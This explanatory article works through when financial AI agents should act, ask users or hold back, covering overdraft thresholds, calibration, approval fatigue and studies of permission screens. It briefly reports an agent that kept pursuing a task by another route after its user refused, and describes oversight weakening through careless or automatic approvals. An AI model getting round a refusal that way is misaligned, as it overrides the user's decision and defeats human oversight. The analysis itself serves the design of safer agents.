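In February 2026, an OpenAI employee built a cryptocurrency trading agent called Lobstar Wilde, gave it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". Within three days of going live, it tried to send a small tip to a stranger on X and instead sent everything it had, according to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026). The agent put the loss at about $250,000. Finder treats the case as an example of software misreading a plain-language instruction, but its article doesn't explain how a small tip became the whole balance or whether the stranger returned any of it.

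Customers of ordinary trading platforms would probably bear such a loss themselves. Finder reviewed the published terms of companies that offer trading agents, including Robinhood, Public, SoFi and Coinbase, and found that they all leave the risk of the agent's decisions with the customer. The insurance on American brokerage accounts doesn't cover such losses either, because it applies when a brokerage fails and customers' assets go missing.

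### Which losses a stricter threshold would have prevented

A threshold can stop a risky action only if the software's estimate reflects the risk. Suppose a savings app uses a three-day-old balance and estimates a 99.5% chance that the account can spare $100, when the true chance is 95%. The transfer passes the 99.1% threshold and would still pass if the company raised it to 99.4%. Fetching a fresh balance would help more than raising the threshold.

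| Loss | Main cause | Would a stricter threshold have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Hello Digit's overdrafts after uncertain forecasts | The company acted on too little confidence | Yes |
| Hello Digit's overdrafts after stale data | The forecast was wrong | Only if the forecast allowed for the age of the data |
| Refunds that Hello Digit refused and interest that it kept | Broken promises | No |
| Bank of America's wrongful freezes | The bank acted on weak evidence | Yes, but it would have paid more false claims unless it also investigated |
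| Weeks without benefits after a wrongful freeze | The bank made mistakes hard to undo | Only by reducing the number of freezes |
| Bank fees on lenders' repeated attempts | Lenders had little reason to count borrowers' costs | Yes |
| Lobstar Wilde's $250,000 tip | The agent sent the wrong amount | Probably not |

Nobody outside Hello Digit can say how many of its overdrafts came from stale data and how many from accurate forecasts that were too uncertain to act on. For the lenders, a rough estimate is that counting the borrower's costs could have avoided up to about half of the $185 in average fees, since $50 came from retrying after a refusal and $39 from extra requests on the same day. The true share is probably lower because some of the repeated attempts were really the next scheduled payment.

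Even a very strict threshold would probably not have stopped Lobstar Wilde's mistake. The agent was trying to send a small tip, so it would have weighed only the loss of a small tip and judged the risk acceptable, but the actual transfer put $250,000 at stake. A fixed limit in the payment software would have caught the mistake, because the software checks the amount about to leave the account, regardless of what the agent is trying to send. Coinbase, for example, lets users cap the size of an agent's trades. With a $50 cap on each payment, the software would have refused to send the agent's whole balance.

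## Choosing the amount and the date

With the $100 transfer, the agent only had to decide whether to make it. When a user asks it to save "whatever I don't need", the agent must also choose the amount and the date. To choose an amount, it needs a forecast of the whole range of possible balances and how likely each part of the range is. It can't work out whether the account can spare $150 from a 99% chance that it can spare $100, or how far the real balance could fall below the most likely one from the most likely balance alone.

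### The newsvendor rule

Economists call the simplest version of this choice the newsvendor problem. A newspaper seller must decide each morning how many copies to buy. Unsold copies are worthless by evening, and running out means losing sales. In 1888, the economist Francis Edgeworth studied the similar problem of how much cash a bank should hold for withdrawals.

The solution, as *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) sets it out, needs only two costs. Let u be the cost of having one unit too few and o the cost of having one too many. The seller should stock enough to meet demand with probability

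u / (u + o)

The rule for buying copies applies the action threshold formula to one copy at a time. Each extra copy is worth buying as long as the chance of needing it, multiplied by u, is at least the chance of not needing it, multiplied by o.

For a savings agent, the stock is the money left in checking. Suppose the account holds $1,000 and payday is 30 days away. The agent forecasts that if it moves nothing, the lowest balance before payday will be normally distributed with a mean of $600 and a standard deviation of $200. Each dollar left idle loses $0.0033 of interest, and each dollar of shortfall costs the user 10 cents to borrow. The agent should therefore leave enough in checking to avoid a shortfall with probability 0.10/(0.10 + 0.0033), or 96.8%. The lowest balance has a 3.2% chance of falling below $229, so the agent should move $229, far less than the $600 the account can spare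 on average.

### Forecasts that should lean to one side

Forecasters usually aim for the average outcome, which is the best target when the cost of an error grows with its square and is the same in both directions. In *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (1969, reprinted 2001), Granger argued that costs in business are rarely like this, and suggested adding a constant to the forecast to shift it towards the less costly error. In *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions* (1999), he concluded that the average is the best forecast only in a very limited class of situations, and that forecasters generally need to supply the whole distribution.

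*Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) shows that a safety margin should grow and shrink with the uncertainty of the forecast. When each unit of error has a fixed cost, but that cost differs between forecasts that are too high and too low, the best forecast is the newsvendor quantile, whatever the shape of the distribution. For a normal distribution, the right margin is therefore a fixed number of standard deviations. The margin in the example is $371, but for a user with a steady salary and fixed bills, the standard deviation might be only $20, which makes the right margin about $37. Keeping the $371 margin for this user would cost $1.22 in lost interest, while using no margin at all would cost $0.82 on average.

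A provider that picks its forecasting model by average accuracy can pick the wrong one. *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) assumed that promising too much solar power costs three times as much as promising too little. One model had a larger squared error than another but lower costs. However, a model trained only to avoid the more expensive error can learn to skew its forecasts. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) warns that a model trained on a single high point of the forecast range can do well just by inflating its forecasts, so the paper trains its models on several points at once. A savings model trained only to avoid overdrafts could likewise learn to forecast low balances for everyone.

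### How much to move when the fee is fixed

The newsvendor rule assumes that being $100 short costs a hundred times as much as being $1 short, but a fixed overdraft fee is the same in both cases. *Financial Forecasting and Analysis for Low-Wage Workers* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) cites figures showing that the average debit that triggers a fee is $24, less than the typical $35 fee. With a fixed fee, the agent has to compare the interest on one more dollar with how much that dollar raises the risk of the fee.

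Let x be the amount moved, F the fee and r the interest per dollar, which is 0.04 × 30/365, or 0.00329. Let m be the average lowest balance ($600) and s its standard deviation ($200). The account overdraws if the lowest balance would have been below x. The user's average gain is

r × x − F × (chance that the lowest balance would have been between 0 and x)

The agent should stop where the next dollar's interest equals the rise in expected fees:

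r = (F / s) × φ(z), where z = (x − m) / s

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve, e^(−z²/2) / √(2π). Rearranging gives

φ(z) = r × s / F = 0.00329 × 200 / 35 = 0.0188

z² = −2 × ln(0.0188 × √(2π)) = 6.11, so z = −2.47 or +2.47

x = 600 − 2.47 × 200 = $106, or x = 600 + 2.47 × 200 = $1,094

The lower answer, $106, is the right one because each dollar beyond it adds more to expected fees than to interest. Moving $106 carries about a 0.7% chance of an overdraft. The average result is worst at $1,094, where the fee is almost certain and further dollars can only add interest. The agent also can't move more than the $1,000 in the account, so the transfer needs a cap at the balance.

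| Amount moved | Interest | Chance of an overdraft | Average extra fees | User's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.33 | 0.6% | $0.17 | +$0.16 |
| $106 | $0.35 | 0.7% | $0.19 | +$0.16 |
| $200 | $0.66 | 2.3% | $0.75 | −$0.09 |
| $355 | $1.17 | 11% | $3.81 | −$2.65 |
| $1,000 | $3.29 | 98% | $34.16 | −$30.87 |

The extra fees leave out the 0.1% chance that the account would have overdrawn anyway, and the results are rounded. Transferring a few dollars more or less than the best amount makes almost no difference. But an agent that only checks whether a transfer is better than doing nothing would approve any amount up to about $183, where the user's average gain falls to zero.

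The $355 row applies the same calculation to a decision-maker who bears only $3.50 of the fee, as a provider might. Then φ(z) = 0.188 and z = −1.23, which gives about $355 and an overdraft risk of about 11%. The user loses an average of $2.65, while the provider comes out $0.79 ahead on average if it gains as much as the user does from each dollar moved. If the provider's share of the fee falls below about $2.40, its best choice jumps to moving the entire $1,000, because the interest on the whole balance then outweighs its part of an almost certain fee. A cap at the balance would not protect the user in that case.

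Improving the forecast helps the user more than fine-tuning the amount. If the standard deviation were $100 instead of $200, the agent could move about $326, and the user's average gain would rise from $0.16 to $0.96. Similarly, *Empowering cash managers to achieve cost savings by improving predictive accuracy* (2016) found that forecasting accuracy was highly correlated with cash-management savings at Spanish textile companies.

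### The rent debit the forecast missed

Real balances don't follow a normal curve, especially at the low end, which is the only part that matters here. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a landlord collects $500 of rent before payday without the agent knowing it is due, and that otherwise the original forecast is right. Moving $106 then carries an overdraft risk of 3.2% instead of 0.7%. The user loses $0.19 on average instead of gaining $0.16, and the best amount to move is zero.

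Even a wider normal curve underestimates the overdraft risk. The possible rent debit lowers the average to $575 and raises the standard deviation to about $228. An agent using those figures in the normal formula would move $24 and estimate the overdraft risk at 0.8%, when it is about 2%. The estimate is too low because the average and standard deviation don't show that the danger comes from one particular bill.

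Forecasting methods can miss such a bill by design. Zhang and colleagues forecast low-wage workers' balances up to 31 days ahead. One of their methods estimates daily spending after removing the largest 10% of transactions, which are usually rare purchases. It adds back the recurring bills it recognises, but an unrecognised rent payment is left out of the forecast. This is reasonable when predicting spending on an ordinary day, but dangerous when deciding how much money to move. An agent can also forecast the overdraft directly. *Know, Grow, and Protect Net Worth* (2023) describes a model that predicts whether an account will incur an overdraft fee in the next week, partly from the number of overdrafts in the past six months and the time since the last one.

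A designer who trusts only the average and the standard deviation can plan for the worst distribution that fits them. Herbert Scarf found a formula for this in 1958. When each dollar short costs 10 cents, his formula would have the agent move about $67 instead of $229. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, explain that Scarf's answer is also the best one for a distribution with very fat tails, where extreme outcomes are much more common than under a normal curve. His answer stays close to the one for a normal curve when the two costs are similar and becomes far more cautious when one is much larger. In their simulations, Scarf's formula did better than assuming a normal curve when even a small share of extreme outcomes was mixed in. But the extra caution costs the user interest. If each dollar short cost 33 cents, the formula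 would leave everything in checking, even for a user whose spending did follow the normal curve.

### Letting the model forecast and the formula choose

Stock-ordering experiments are evidence against letting a language model skip these steps and name an amount itself, at least for older and smaller models. In *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025), models ordered an item that sold for 12 francs, with demand equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. The best order was 225 when the item cost 3 francs and 75 when it cost 9. GPT-4 ordered about 182 and 175 on average, so tripling the cost hardly changed its order. This bias towards average demand persisted when the prompt included the formula. Most models tested in *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) had a similar bias, though GPT-4.1 and a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash largely overcame it in this task.

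*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu et al., 2026) compared several ways of dividing the work between a language model and a standard formula on 1,320 ordering problems. As running out became more costly relative to overstocking, the share of periods with stock left over rose from 47% to 60% when the formula chose the amounts, but only from 74% to 76% when Gemini 3 Flash chose them alone. When delivery times were fixed, the best results came from letting the model forecast demand and the formula choose the order. The model could recognise that swimwear sells in summer, and the formula took proper account of the costs.

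That division of labor did badly when a quarter of orders never arrived, because the formula could not account for them. The model did much better when it made the final decision. A savings formula would have the same weakness if a paycheck went missing, so the model needs a way to stop a transfer when the formula's assumptions no longer hold.

Newer models can do well with the right tools. *Forecast Workflow Bench* (Nagashima, 2026) tested agents on choosing electricity and cycle-hire capacity when shortages cost more than surpluses. The agents could buy forecasts and use an optimizer that turned a forecast into amounts. GPT-6 Astra's choices cost about 4% less than those of the best free method, which used past demand at the same hour of day, and the model spent only 2.5% of its forecasting budget. All the small local models did worse than that free method. The result doesn't show that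 Astra could weigh the costs without the optimizer, but a savings agent can use one too.

### Waiting for the paycheck

Choosing the date can matter more than fine-tuning the amount. Suppose the agent is considering the $100 transfer on the 1st, a paycheck is due on the 11th, and the account can spare the money unless the paycheck is late. Waiting until the 11th costs ten days' interest, or $0.11, and by then the agent will know whether the paycheck has arrived.

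If there is a 3% chance of a late paycheck, transferring now loses the user $0.72 on average. Never transferring gains nothing. Waiting, and transferring only if the paycheck arrives, gains an average of $0.21, which is 97% of the remaining $0.22 of interest. Waiting is still better when the chance of a late paycheck is only 0.5%. Transferring now passes the 99.1% threshold in that case, but it gains $0.15 on average, while waiting gains $0.22.

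The 99.1% threshold applies if the agent must act today or never. If it can act later, holding back today costs only $0.11, and the threshold for acting today rises to 35/35.11, or 99.7%.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the value of keeping a choice open into environmental economics. In the standard example, a landowner can develop a piece of land now or preserve it for the time being. Development is permanent, while preservation lets the owner decide later, when they know more about what the land is worth. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compares an owner who chooses after learning the facts with one who has to fix the plan in advance. The first owner does at least as well on average, because they can pick the best option for whatever the facts turn out to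 be, while the second has to pick the single plan with the best average result. The value of keeping the choice open is therefore never negative, and it doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

By waiting, the owner still gives up any income from developing early, just as the agent gives up $0.11. Waiting is worthwhile only if the agent will learn something and can still act on it. OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that delay gains nothing when the uncertainty can't be resolved. If the main risk is a car repair that could come at any time, the agent gains little by transferring on the 11th instead of the 1st.

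Paying a bill too late can also lose money. Suppose an $80 bill is due on the 15th with a $30 late fee. Paying on the 1st carries a 3% chance of a $35 overdraft fee, an expected cost of $1.05. Paying on the 15th avoids most of that risk, but if a bank outage or a missed processing deadline gives the payment a 5% chance of arriving late, the expected cost is $1.50. If the paycheck has arrived by the 12th, the agent can pay then with perhaps a 0.2% chance of being late, an expected cost of $0.06. If it hasn't arrived, the agent still has time to wait another day or warn the user. The best date is soon after the last useful information arrives, with enough time left to retry a failed payment. Waiting longer would earn less than a cent a day in interest on the $80.

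### Making mistakes cheaper

An agent can also act on less certain forecasts if its mistakes cost less. Suppose it announces each savings transfer a day in advance, and the user cancels 60% of the transfers that would have caused an overdraft. The average cost of a wrong transfer falls from $35 to $14, and the threshold falls to 14/14.33, or 97.7%. The table shows the same calculation for two other safeguards, with illustrative figures.

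| Action and safeguard | Cost of a wrong action | Cost of a missed action | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 savings transfer: the user cancels 60% of wrong transfers in time | $35 → $14 | $0.33 | 99.1% → 97.7% |
| $200 invoice that may be false: the agent can recall 70% of wrong payments | $200 → $60 | $5 | 97.6% → 92.3% |
| $50 purchase from a seller who may charge $500: the card refuses anything over $60 | $500 → $60 | $5 | 99.0% → 92.3% |

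A cap lowers the threshold only if it reduces the possible loss by a larger proportion than the possible gain. The $60 card limit does this, because a legitimate $50 purchase still goes through. Capping savings transfers at $50 halves the interest but not the fee, so it raises the threshold to 99.5%.

Cheaper mistakes also justify larger transfers. If a mistake costs $14 on average instead of the $35 fee, the transfer-size formula gives $186 instead of $106, and the user's average gain rises from $0.16 to $0.36. The user gains because a cancellation prevents the fee rather than changing who pays it.

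The share of mistakes that the safeguard catches has to be estimated from mistaken transfers, not all transfers. A user may cancel transfers before a holiday they know about but miss the forgotten insurance payment that causes most of the overdrafts. Recalls also work only when the agent has enough warning. A pending card purchase may give it a day or two to bring money back from savings, while an unexpected direct debit may give it no warning at all. A cancellation window prevents no mistakes for a user who never reads the notices, so the right threshold for that user is still 99.1%.

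## When to ask the user first

An agent with an uncertain forecast can also ask the user, who may remember that the rent goes out on the 3rd. It needs a rule for when the answer is worth the interruption.

### Act, ask or hold back

Let q be the cost of asking, which includes the user's time and the annoyance of being interrupted. Suppose for now that the user always gives the right answer. With p, W and M as before, the agent has three choices:

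| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act | (1 − p) × W |
| Ask | q |
| Hold back | p × M |

Acting is at least as good as asking when (1 − p) × W ≤ q, which gives the upper boundary:

p ≥ 1 − q / W

Holding back is at least as good as asking when p × M ≤ q, which gives the lower one:

p ≤ q / M

The agent should ask when its forecast falls between the two boundaries. Suppose the user is so keen to save that each successful transfer is worth $5 to them. A wrong transfer still costs $35, and a question takes a minute that the user values at $0.50. The agent should then act above about 98.6%, hold back below 10%, and ask in between. At a forecast of 95%, acting costs an average of $1.75 and holding back costs $4.75, so the agent should ask the $0.50 question.

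If the agent couldn't ask, its threshold for acting would be 35/40, or 87.5%. Being able to ask therefore makes it act alone less often and hold back less often. Asking helps most at 87.5%, where acting and holding back both cost about $4.38 on average, so the agent should never ask if a question costs more than that. In general, asking can be worthwhile only if q is less than W × M / (W + M).

The upper boundary comes from pattern recognition. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that classifies things, such as printed characters, should leave a case to a person. Under his reject rule, best known from a 1970 paper, the machine answers only if its best guess has a probability of being right above a threshold set by the costs. If a wrong answer costs $35 and passing the case on costs $0.50, that threshold is also 98.6%.

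### The cost of an interruption

For the ordinary $100 transfer, a missed action costs $0.33 and asking the user costs $0.50, so holding back is cheaper than asking whatever the forecast. Even if the question took the user only half a minute and cost $0.25, asking could save at most about $0.08.

Asking the user once can be worth the cost if the answer covers many transfers. Asking every month costs $6 a year, while twelve successful transfers earn less than $4. The user could instead spend a minute agreeing to a standing rule, such as "move $100 a month when you are at least 99.1% sure I won't need it, and always leave $500 in checking". If the agent's forecasts are 99.5% certain, the transfers gain about $1.86 a year on average, or $1.36 after subtracting the cost of the question. A standing rule needs limits like the $500 floor, and preferably an end date. *Reframing LLM Agent Security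 as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" settings reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that accounted for the cost of bothering users when it offered help. It scanned each email that a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability and the costs, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If the user ignored a question, LookOut apologized and disappeared.

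A wrong guess by LookOut meant a click or two of extra work for its user, so acting on a moderate probability did little harm. An account agent's mistakes can do more harm, but Horvitz's recommendation to do less when uncertain still suits it well. When LookOut couldn't tell which day a message meant, it showed the whole week. Similarly, an account agent that isn't sure about an invoice can prepare the payment and leave it unsent.

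Horvitz also recommended waiting for a less distracting moment. A question that takes a minute on its own might take ten seconds in a weekly summary that the user already reads. If those ten seconds cost about $0.08, asking about the ordinary savings transfer is worthwhile when the agent is between roughly 25% and 99.8% confident that the user wants it, although waiting up to a week for the summary can cost another $0.08 in interest. A bill due this afternoon can't wait for the summary, so the agent has to interrupt the user or decide alone.

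If the user doesn't answer a question, the agent should go back to the 87.5% threshold and not count silence as approval. If the user answers only half of the questions and the agent follows this rule for the rest, the boundaries for asking in the $5 example move to 20% and 97.1%.

### Users who approve too easily

A careless "yes" is worse than no answer, because the agent can't tell it from a considered one. Let r be the fraction of wrong actions that the user catches when asked, and suppose the user never rejects a good one. Asking now costs

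q + (1 − p) × (1 − r) × W

because the user still suffers the errors they let through. Acting is at least as good when (1 − p) × r × W ≤ q, so the upper boundary becomes

p ≥ 1 − q / (r × W)

The lower boundary also rises, to (q + (1 − r) × W) / (M + (1 − r) × W), because asking no longer protects the user from a doubtful action. The table gives both boundaries for the example with costs of $35, $5 and $0.50.

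| Wrong actions the user catches | Hold back below | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.0% | 98.6% |
| 75% | 67.3% | 98.1% |
| 50% | 80.0% | 97.1% |
| 25% | 85.6% | 94.3% |
| 10% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

If the user catches half of the errors, the agent should act without asking when its forecast is above 97.1%. At a forecast of 70%, where it would previously have asked, it should hold back. If the user catches less than about 11% of errors, asking isn't worth $0.50 at any forecast.

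Real catch rates can be that low. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the agent in the example should ask only between about 87.2% and 89.5%, and with 5% it should never ask.

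The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone approving a payment from their own account. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. A similar check might catch a payment to the wrong company, but it couldn't account for a car repair that only the user knows about.

People also seem to become less careful over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and their comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient about all code. But the agents may have improved, which would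 make approving more of their code reasonable, and the study didn't measure code quality directly.

Some people stop reading approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the actions were approved automatically, sometimes because users had turned on a mode that allows every action so they wouldn't have to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases the request didn't make clear what the command would do.

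Because of these habits, a measured catch rate depends partly on the provider's own design, and it can mislead anyone who uses it to set the boundaries. If a provider sends too many vague requests, its users will catch few errors. The provider could then apply the formula correctly, conclude that asking is useless, and let the agent act alone more often. At a forecast of 90%, acting alone costs the user $3.50 on average. Asking costs $3.83 if the user catches 5% of errors and $1.38 if the user catches 75%. The provider should therefore try asking less often and more clearly before it gives up on asking.

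A provider can also gain by asking too often. Suppose it pays 10% of the cost of an overdraft when its agent acted alone, and nothing when the user approved the transfer. If the forecast chance of avoiding an overdraft is 99.5%, a question takes $0.50 worth of the user's attention and prevents at most $0.18 of expected loss. The provider still prefers to ask, because approval shifts its share of the loss to the user. A rule that left the provider's share unchanged after a careless approval would remove this incentive.

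Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of individual permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against treating repeated approval as trust, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

Users pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject many plans because they want a different approach, not because they have noticed a danger. Even so, the difference is a reason to ask account holders about a standing rule for their savings rather than about each transfer.

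### Recent systems that decide when to ask

Four 2026 papers work out when an AI system should ask or hand over a decision. None tested real account actions, but each deals with a complication that the simple rule leaves out.

The simple rule assumes that an answer removes all doubt. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) allows for answers that remove only some of it. The value of information is the expected result of the best decision after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of the best decision now. The agent asks only if that difference outweighs the downside of asking. An answer that couldn't change the decision has no value. If a user would say yes to "do you want to save more?" whether or not the rent is due, the question can't help the agent decide about the $100.

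In one method, a language model estimates how likely each possible user intention is, simulates the answers to several questions, and updates its estimates after each simulated answer. Researchers tested it on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, choosing flights, and shopping in a simulated store, where they had removed details from the shopping request. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

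The method did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. In one set of guessing games, with the highest penalty per question, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. This weakness matters for small transfers, where the burden of answering a question can easily outweigh the value of the decision. The method also applies the same penalty to every question, although a user's tenth interruption of the day is probably more annoying than the first.

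The helper may also be wrong. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studied in August how a small language model could hand a task to a stronger one partway through. The small model keeps updating its probability of success as it works. At the end of its attempt, it should hand over if that probability is below

(the helper's chance of being right) − (cost of handing over) / (cost of a wrong answer)

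If a helper is right 90% of the time, and the penalty is 0.15 for a handover and 1 for an error, the agent should hand over when its confidence is below 75%. With an infallible helper, that threshold would rise to 85%. Earlier in the task, waiting can be better than handing over because the next step may settle the doubt. For example, an agent can wait for a paycheck to arrive before moving money.

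In a test on 257 programming tasks, the small model solved 62.3% alone. Handing over 37% of the tasks to a stronger model raised the success rate to 74.7%. The amount of generated text stayed about the same because the small model abandoned many failing attempts early. The test used one fixed boundary, not the full method for deciding when to wait. The stronger model also failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one got wrong. Users won't always know the answer either, especially when the agent is unsure because a bill is unexpected.

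Misplaced confidence did the most damage in Shaikh's simulation. Making 30% of the failing cases look like successes reduced accuracy from 95.2% to 85.7%. It also reduced the share of cases handed over from 47% to 37%, so the system asked for help less often even though it needed help more.

How confident an agent should be before acting can depend on what it is unsure about. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) considers robots that must execute, question or refuse an instruction, which can be clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. Each combination of response and condition has its own cost. For example, carrying out an unsafe instruction costs 20, while asking about a clear one costs 1. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is ambiguous, the robot should execute it when it is more than about 83% confident that the instruction is clear. If the doubt is whether the instruction is unsafe, the threshold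 is about 95%.

An account agent could make a similar distinction between an invoice with an unclear amount and one that may be fraudulent. Asking about the second is riskier, because the answer could come from the fraudster. Derner likewise sets a higher penalty for asking about an unsafe instruction, because a person who insists may get the robot to carry it out. To keep the fraudster from answering, an agent should ask the user through its own app, not by replying to the email that contained the invoice.

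CATWAY calculates the decision outside the language model, using probabilities fitted to labelled examples. On 441 household instructions, its average cost was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for agents that let the model decide directly. It carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the household and new-domain tests. It was also more cautious with clear household instructions, carrying out 72% of them at once, compared with 92% for a plain prompt. The tests used written instructions and no physical robot.

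Derner also found that asking a model the same question repeatedly is a poor way to measure its doubt. Ten answers were unanimous for 74–98% of instructions, depending on the model. For two of the six model setups, a version that relied only on these votes never carried out a clear instruction without asking. An agent can't apply boundaries of 97.1% and 98.6% if its only measure of confidence is almost always ten votes out of ten.

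An action can also go wrong in several ways at once. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, also published in November, adapted Chow's rule to voice agents, which may mishear a command or obey someone other than their user. Their agent acts when

p ≥ 1 − κ / (G + C)

where κ is the cost of asking, G the gain from the right action and C the loss from a wrong one. G appears because the answer can lead to the right action instead of just stopping the wrong one. If the agent is about to send a parcel to number 50, the user can correct it to 15. With G = 1 and κ = 0.3, the boundary is 85% for an action that could lose 1 and about 97% for one that could lose 10.

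The probability p must be the probability that every part of the action is right. Suppose an account agent is 99% sure of the amount, 99% sure of the payee and 99% sure that the user authorized the payment. If the three are independent, it is only 97% sure that the whole payment is right. If the upper boundary is 98.6%, the agent should ask first, even though each 99% figure alone is high enough to act on.

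In tests on smart-glasses recordings, a voice agent that decided for itself when to act responded to 41% of the speech meant for someone else. It responded to 8% when it used Latif and colleagues' best-studied decision rule, which approximates the formula. With that rule, the agent still served 85% of genuine requests if every question it asked got a useful answer, and 79% if one in five didn't. It asked a question in about a third of all cases, and in many of them it interrupted a conversation between other people. The researchers classed payments as high-risk, but they scored the agent's proposed actions on recordings and didn't move any money.

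### What a useful question shows

An agent asking a user to approve a transfer should show the amount, the payee, the worst outcome, who would bear it, and whether anyone can undo it, because "Allow this transfer?" alone gives the user almost nothing to judge. The agent should also state what it doesn't know, since that is the reason for asking.

| | $100 savings transfer | $400 invoice paid by instant transfer |
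|---|---|---|
| **Amount** | $100, leaving $900 in checking | $400, compared with $80 last month |
| **Payee** | Your own savings account | A company you have not paid before |
| **Worst outcome** | A $35 overdraft fee if the rent goes out before payday | You lose $400 if the invoice is false |
| **Who pays** | You pay the fee, and we do not refund it | You, unless the recipient returns the money |
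| **Can anyone undo it?** | You can move the $100 back, but that will not cancel a fee | Probably not |
| **What the agent does not know** | Whether your rent is due before payday | Whether you ordered this work |

When the agent asks for approval, it also has to disclose any earlier actions that affect the decision. Suppose the agent reads a fraudulent email, changes the bank details saved for the electricity company, and then asks to pay the usual $80 bill. The amount and the company's name look right, so the user will probably approve. The agent needs to tell the user that it changed the bank details and where the new ones came from.

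Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested screens designed for this problem. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. With a conventional request, they approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions. With a screen that repeated the user's original instruction, gave the exact action and stated its combined effect, they approved 24.2%. Approval of safe actions also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%, and the median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds.

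The clearer screen would be worth the extra time in the example with costs of $35 and $5. With a forecast of 90% and time valued at $0.50 a minute, asking costs an average of $2.44 with the conventional request and $1.76 with the clearer one. These figures include the cost of errors users approve and good transfers they reject. Everyday users would probably catch fewer errors than the volunteers did, because far fewer than half of an account agent's requests are likely to be bad.

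Most of the improvement came from giving users more information. A plain log of the same facts in chronological order reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the further drop to 24.2% could be due to chance. With each screen, users approved 7 of 30 requests where the danger depended on a chain of several steps. For a payment that depends on a long chain of earlier actions, holding back may be safer than relying on the user to spot the problem.

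The software should take the details from the payment it is about to send, not from the agent's description of it. A language model that misreads an invoice will describe the wrong payment as confidently as the right one. Hossain and colleagues also recommend checking again if any detail changes after the user approves. Approval to pay the electricity company $80 should not cover paying it $800 or sending $80 to a different account.

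An agent that needs to ask the user about a payment has to ask before sending it. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), most agents complete tasks on their own and leave the user to inspect the final result. Checking afterward is reasonable for a draft email but useless for an instant transfer, because the money has already been sent.

A refusal should apply to the purpose of an action, not only to its method. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. If a user refuses to move $100 into savings because the rent is due, the agent shouldn't propose two transfers of $50.

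## Checking the probabilities and the error rate

The rules for acting, asking and holding back work only if the agent's probabilities are accurate, especially near the top of the scale.

Suppose the agent reports a 99.5% chance that each of 1,000 savings transfers of $100 will not cause an overdraft. This is above the 99.1% threshold, so it makes them all. If the forecasts are accurate, five transfers cause an overdraft, and the users gain $153 after fees. If the true figure is 95%, 50 cause an overdraft, and the users lose $1,437.

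When the true probability is below the threshold, acting costs the user more than holding back by an average of

(threshold − true probability) × (W + M)

For this transfer, W + M is $35.33, so each percentage point of shortfall costs about $0.35, slightly more than the $0.33 of interest a successful transfer earns. If the agent is underconfident, the user loses at most that interest.

A provider has to measure discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination is how well an agent's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and a well-calibrated agent can lack it. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 accounts have a 99.9% chance of being able to spare the money, and the other 100 have a 94% chance. An agent that reports 99.3% for every account is well calibrated, because about 99.3% of the transfers succeed. But it makes all 1,000 transfers, and the users gain only $86. An agent that could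 tell the two groups apart would make just the 900 safer transfers, and the users would gain $265. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that a model that always states its average accuracy has no calibration error but also no discrimination.

### How many cases it takes

If an agent's true failure rate is e, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/e. So after n cases with no failures, a provider can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The table gives the number of cases needed to show that an agent meets a threshold, for different numbers of failures.

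| Threshold | Failure rate it allows | Cases needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
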